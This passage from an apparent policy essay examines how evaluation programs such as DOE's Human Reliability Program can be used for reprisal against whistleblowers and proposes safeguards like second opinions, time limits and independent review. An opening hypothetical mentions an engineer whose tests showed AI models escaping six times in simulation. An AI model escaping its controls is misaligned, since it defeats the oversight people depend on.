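Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed of what they are doing about the report. An employee who sues benefits from the same burden of proof as in a Part 708 case.

The hypothetical engineer would have a reasonable case under SB 53. Testing models is her job, and directors probably count as people with authority over her. But she would have to argue that six escapes in a simulation pointed to a danger on the scale the law requires, and her supervisor would disagree. The law covers disclosures, so she would need another defense for refusing to turn off the monitoring tool. An office employee who happened to see the results might not qualify, because the law protects only people in certain jobs. It would not protect either employee for going to a journalist.

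Putting AI staff into the HRP by contract would not automatically give them the protections that nuclear workers have. Part 708 covers contractors whose work relates directly to activities at sites that the Department owns or leases. An AI company's offices could fall outside Part 708 even if Part 712 applied there. The engineer's best chance in court might be the *Gonzales* ruling, which applies in California and treated a contractor's temporary removal as something a jury could examine. A revocation by a federal Manager would be much harder for her to challenge.

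California also gives employees some access to what a background investigator finds. When an employer hires an outside company for certain investigations, state law requires the employer to disclose their nature and scope in writing, get the employee's consent and let the employee request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, who works for a group that counters economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

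Just Security suggests two ways around this problem. The federal government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access, or Congress could override the state rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Withholding the file would make sense when showing it to a suspected spy would reveal how investigators found her. But an innocent employee might never learn that her file contained a hostile supervisor's accusation. A nuclear worker who loses her certification at least receives a letter with the Manager's reasons.

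## Rules that could keep evaluation from being used as reprisal

The Department of Energy could make reprisal harder while keeping a supervisor's power to stop a dangerous employee immediately. Three other systems have rules that might help. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fitness for Duty Programs* (2008), 10 CFR Part 26, covers workers at commercial reactors and people who guard, measure or transport certain weapons-usable material at private plants. Some of the people in the second group do much the same jobs as HRP members. The military's Personnel Reliability Program covers service members who work with nuclear weapons. Part 339 of Title 5 limits when federal agencies may order medical and psychiatric examinations of their civilian employees.

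Nobody seems to have published a study of whether any of these systems reduces reprisal, so the best available test of most safeguards is whether they would have changed cases like those of Leslie Smith, Brien Williams and Roman Gonzales.

### Keeping disclosures out of the evidence

The Department could forbid HRP officials to count a protected disclosure as evidence of unreliability. This would block the crudest abuse, in which a supervisor cites the technician's repeated reports about the alarm as proof of hostility toward authority. A related military rule, Section 1090a of Title 10, forbids referring a service member for a mental health evaluation as a reprisal for a protected communication, such as a report to an inspector general. But enforcing that rule requires proving a motive, which is hard. The HRP rule would be easier to apply because an official could strike a sentence from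 a review without deciding why the supervisor wrote it.

The rule would do little harm to security if it covered only the content of the disclosure. Officials could still have considered Nidal Hasan's defense of suicide bombing, because it was not a report of danger or illegality.

Even with the exclusion, a supervisor could report that the technician raised her voice and leave out the alarm. If the technician refuses to enter the vault, officials could inspect the alarm, which the site needs to do anyway, before judging her refusal.

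### Who writes the review

Supervisors have a reason to write unfavorable reviews of employees who have accused them. If a site barred an accused supervisor from writing the employee's yearly review, it would lose the judgment of the person who knows the employee's work best. It could recover much of the information by letting the supervisor submit dated facts, such as a missed shift, while another manager talks to the employee's coworkers and writes the conclusions.

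The rule's effect would depend heavily on its wording. A rule that barred only supervisors named in a complaint would have let Smith's manager, Eddie Price, write her review, because she did not complain to the company about retaliation until eleven weeks after it. If any hazard report were enough to bar a supervisor, nearly every supervisor of a conscientious crew would have to step aside.

A site could instead require a second manager to sign any review that is much worse than the previous year's, after asking the supervisor for examples. The Y-12 psychologist noticed the change in Price's reviews because he could compare them. Sites could probably add this step without a new regulation. The Department of Energy requires each HRP management official to write an implementation plan and update it every two years, and the Manager could approve a plan that included it.

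The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) has proposed dropping the yearly supervisory review at civil plants for employees whose supervisors see them often enough to form a reasonable opinion. The change is meant to reduce redundant work, not to prevent reprisal. A hostile supervisor would lose one scheduled chance to criticize an employee but could still report her at any time. The employee would lose the chance to build a run of favorable reviews, which can make a sudden accusation look suspicious. The proposal would also let plants discard access records after three years instead of five.

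### A second opinion from outside

A second evaluation by an outside clinician could help an employee whose psychologist is biased, careless or too ready to believe her supervisor, but the commercial nuclear rules forbid it. Under section 26.189, in FindLaw's copy current to January 2025, neither the worker nor the employer may seek a second determination of fitness after the employer's own qualified professional has made one. That professional can revise the finding in light of new information, including from the worker. Nobody else may revise it unless the professional has left.

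The ban protects workers as well as plants, because an employer can't keep ordering evaluations until one goes against the worker. Without such a ban, CNS could have sought another opinion on Smith after its psychologist twice recommended in her favor. The section also requires employers, where practicable, to help a new professional consult their predecessor. A similar duty might have helped Gonzales, whose medication became unacceptable after Battelle hired a new doctor.

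Plant workers can challenge a drug test more easily than a psychologist's opinion. A worker who fails a drug test can ask a second certified laboratory to retest the specimen, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that many plants let the worker choose from a list of every certified laboratory in the country. Yet a drug test has less need of a second check, because a laboratory result is more objective than a psychologist's opinion.

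Under Part 339, a federal agency chooses the examiner, but it must let the employee submit records from her own doctor and must consider them. It generally may not order a psychiatric examination until a general medical examination has failed to find a physical explanation for her behavior. But an exception for jobs whose medical standards include a psychological assessment would probably cover federal employees in the HRP.

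How much a second opinion weakens security depends on what happens when the clinicians disagree. Suppose a site evaluates 1,000 healthy and 100 impaired employees, and each clinician flags 5 percent of the healthy employees and 90 percent of the impaired ones. The site's own clinician would flag 50 healthy employees and 90 impaired ones.

| What happens to the people flagged (all figures assumed) | Healthy people who return | Impaired people who return |
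|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 0 of 50 | 0 of 90 |
| An outside clinician can overrule the first | About 48 | 9 |
| A third clinician decides when the first two disagree | About 45 | About 1 |

A third opinion would keep nearly all the benefit for healthy employees and remove most of the added risk, though it would help less if clinicians tended to make the same mistakes. The Family and Medical Leave Act uses a similar arrangement for disputes about whether an employee is ill enough to take leave. The employer and employee jointly approve the third doctor, whose opinion binds them both. Outside clinicians for the HRP would need to understand the job and might need a clearance, so the Department could use psychologists from its other sites.

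The Department could also test its evaluators by sending HRP psychologists invented case files that differ only in whether the employee had recently complained. Nuclear plants run a similar test on their drug laboratories by sending them disguised samples with known contents, and the Commission reports that these reveal unsatisfactory work every year. If the psychologists found the complainers unfit more often, the Department would have evidence of bias without waiting for a real employee to be harmed.

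### A time limit, with pay kept

A time limit would make it harder to leave an employee on temporary removal for months, as happened to Williams and Gonzales.

A rule could require a federal official to confirm an employee's removal within 10 working days, give the employee the reasons, and repeat the review every 30 days. If the official missed a deadline, the case would pass to someone more senior while the employee stayed away from the material. This would be safer than automatically returning the employee to the vault, which could put a dangerous person back to work because a busy official missed a deadline. A separate schedule could apply during treatment.

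The employee should keep her normal pay, including usual overtime. Otherwise a supervisor could punish her financially with an accusation that officials later reject. Full pay would also give the contractor a reason to settle the case quickly, though that reason would be weaker if the Department reimbursed the wages.

Section 26.189 partly separates safety from punishment. If there is a significant basis for concern about a worker but no conclusive evidence of a violation, the professional must find the worker unfit, and the employer may not impose sanctions. If there is neither, the professional must find the worker fit. This is a higher threshold for finding someone unfit than the HRP's rule that any doubt counts against the employee. However, the section does not mention pay, so an employer might argue that unpaid leave is a precaution rather than a sanction.

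The law on security clearances protects employees less than these proposals would. Section 3341(b) of Title 50 calls for policies that, where practicable, let federal employees who allege reprisal keep their government jobs during an appeal. But it does not let them appeal a suspension for an investigation that lasts a year or less.

### Review when a removal follows a disclosure

An employee who has been removed may not know that she can complain, or may be afraid to, so the Department could require an independent review whenever a removal or medical referral follows a protected disclosure within a set period. The reviewer would ask whether the site would have done the same to an employee who behaved similarly but made no disclosure.

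The period should be fairly long. The Y-12 psychologist recommended Smith's temporary removal 110 days after she complained to the ethics office, so a 90-day period starting from her complaint would have ended 20 days before the recommendation.

Many removals that follow a disclosure will have nothing to do with it, but the extra work would probably be manageable. Suppose that each year 450 of 9,000 HRP members make a protected disclosure, and officials remove 4 percent of all members for unrelated reasons. About nine removals a year would then fall within six months after a disclosure by chance. That number would rise to about 90 if every routine maintenance report counted as a disclosure and half the members made one.

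The reviewer would have to know whether an employee had made a disclosure, but the review should not reveal this to her supervisor. HRP offices could send every removal notice to the Office of Hearings and Appeals or the inspector general, who would check it against a confidential list of employees who had made disclosures. An employee who had reported anonymously would have to identify herself to get a review.

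Existing systems provide some independence, but not enough. In the Personnel Reliability Program, a member's commander usually decides on certification, and a more senior official, who may be in the same chain of command, reviews decisions to decertify. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Review process for fitness-for-duty policy violations* (2008) entitles an accused worker to the grounds for the decision, a chance to respond and an impartial reviewer from outside the fitness program. If the worker wins, the employer must correct or delete the inaccurate records.

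That reviewer may still be a manager at the same plant. The right also applies only to findings that a worker violated the fitness policy. A worker whom a psychologist finds unfit without a violation gets no review under this section and can't seek a second evaluation. A hostile supervisor might try to bring about this kind of finding.

### What a retaliation judge could order

A judge who finds that a contractor retaliated against an employee may still be unable to restore her HRP certification. If so, the contractor can get rid of her for the price of back pay and legal costs.

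The Department could probably close this gap by regulation, since OHA's judges work for the Department and the Egan rule limits only outside bodies. Congress would have to pass a law to give a court the same power over a federal revocation.

An employee can be the victim of retaliation and still be unfit for the job. A supervisor may take revenge on someone who really does drink before work, and an order to certify her immediately would put her back in the vault. A better order would cancel the supervisor's notice and require officials who were not involved to evaluate her again within, say, 30 days. If they found no independent reason for concern, they would have to certify her and could not treat the discredited accusation as a remaining doubt.

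When an employee claims that officials withdrew her clearance in reprisal, Congress requires reviewers to give the agency's assessment of the security threat the "utmost deference" (Section 3341(j) of Title 50). A similar rule for the HRP would reduce the risk of returning a dangerous person to duty, but would also make it easier for officials to disguise a reprisal as a security judgment.

### Published counts

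Yearly figures for each site could show how many people lost their HRP duties, why and for how long, how many returned, and how many had made a disclosure before they were removed. A supervisor could still retaliate once without it being noticeable in the totals, but a site that often removed people after they complained would stand out.

Some of the information already exists, because the Department of Energy requires a yearly report to headquarters from each site's medical director on HRP medical activity, and written reasons whenever an official reinstates a removed employee. Publishing combined totals for small sites would make it harder for outsiders to identify employees or work out how many guards were off duty.

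The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has found such records useful. Plants have reported their fitness-for-duty results to it every year for about 35 years. The results show that contractors' workers test positive two to three times as often as the plants' own employees, and that attempts to cheat account for 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year. The Commission cites this record in proposing to cut the yearly random testing rate for most plant employees from 50 to 25 percent. However, the figures do not measure reprisal.

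Readers would have to interpret HRP reinstatement rates carefully. If one site reinstated half the people it removed and another reinstated 5 percent, the first might have hostile supervisors, or the second might have officials who rarely overrule supervisors. Officials might also hesitate to reinstate people if they thought it would make their site look bad.

### Employees who complain first to gain protection

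Several of these safeguards would give employees who expect to be removed a reason to complain first. A guard with a drinking problem could report a broken radio on Monday, fail an alcohol test on Tuesday and call his removal a reprisal. The safeguard would be dangerous if the complaint kept him armed and at his post.

The best rule would stop access immediately, as the HRP does now, but leave pay and rank unchanged and delay the final decision until an independent review is finished. The guard would still give up his weapon on Tuesday. Complaining would get him a review and perhaps a few weeks' pay, but no extra time near nuclear material. His review could be short because a breath test doesn't depend on his supervisor's opinion, while an accusation of hostility would need a fuller review.

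Part 708 already has some deterrents against false complaints. The Department of Energy requires employees to state that the facts in their complaint are true, and officials can dismiss a frivolous complaint. The rules also exclude complaints about misconduct that the employee deliberately caused without direction from the employer. Harsher penalties might deter more false complaints, but they would also frighten honest employees who weren't sure they could prove their case.

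The Department could deny the automatic review to anyone who made a disclosure after their supervisor recorded a concern about them. That would discourage last-minute complaints, but it would also encourage supervisors to keep a file of minor faults on everyone. To limit this, the Department could count a record only if the supervisor sent it to the HRP management official at the time. The site would still need to hear about problems such as a guard's broken radio, because even a self-interested complaint can be true.

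Losing access can still harm an honest employee. A technician who reported a broken alarm can no longer show it to anyone, and her colleagues may assume she is unstable. An AI engineer could lose access to the test results that support her warning. When a site removes someone who has disclosed a hazard, it should therefore have to preserve the relevant records and send someone else to check the hazard within a few days. A supervisor who removed the technician to hide the broken alarm would then draw attention to it.

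### What an AI company could adopt alone

An AI company that designed its own evaluation program could adopt most of these safeguards without waiting for Congress.

| Safeguard | Could the company adopt it alone? |
|---|---|
| Excluding disclosures from the evidence | Yes, in its evaluation policy |
| Barring an accused supervisor from the review | Yes, although a small team might need a manager from elsewhere in the company |
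| Second opinion from an outside clinician | Yes, if it paid for the evaluation and agreed to accept a third opinion |
| Time limit with pay kept | Yes, and it could let employees keep earning shares during the removal |
| Automatic independent review | Partly, because the company would choose and pay the reviewer |
| A judge's power to restore access | Only through an agreement such as binding arbitration; giving courts a general power would need a statute |
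| Published counts | Yes, but comparable figures from every company would probably need a legal requirement |

A company could drop any safeguard that existed only in its policy. It could make the safeguards harder to withdraw by writing them into employment contracts, which employees might enforce in court. Binding companies that refused to do this would still require a statute. If employees joined the HRP itself under a federal contract, the company could restrain its own supervisors but could not change the Manager's powers or the rule on doubt.

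The Department of Energy could adopt most of the safeguards for the HRP by amending Part 712, but they might not last. The Department withdrew the expiry plan in July but could still adopt it, and under that plan amending a regulation would not postpone its expiry date. The Department also said its general policy is to withdraw regulations unless a statute requires them or they are critical to the public interest. Safeguards that Congress wrote into law would be more secure because the Department alone could not repeal them or let them expire.
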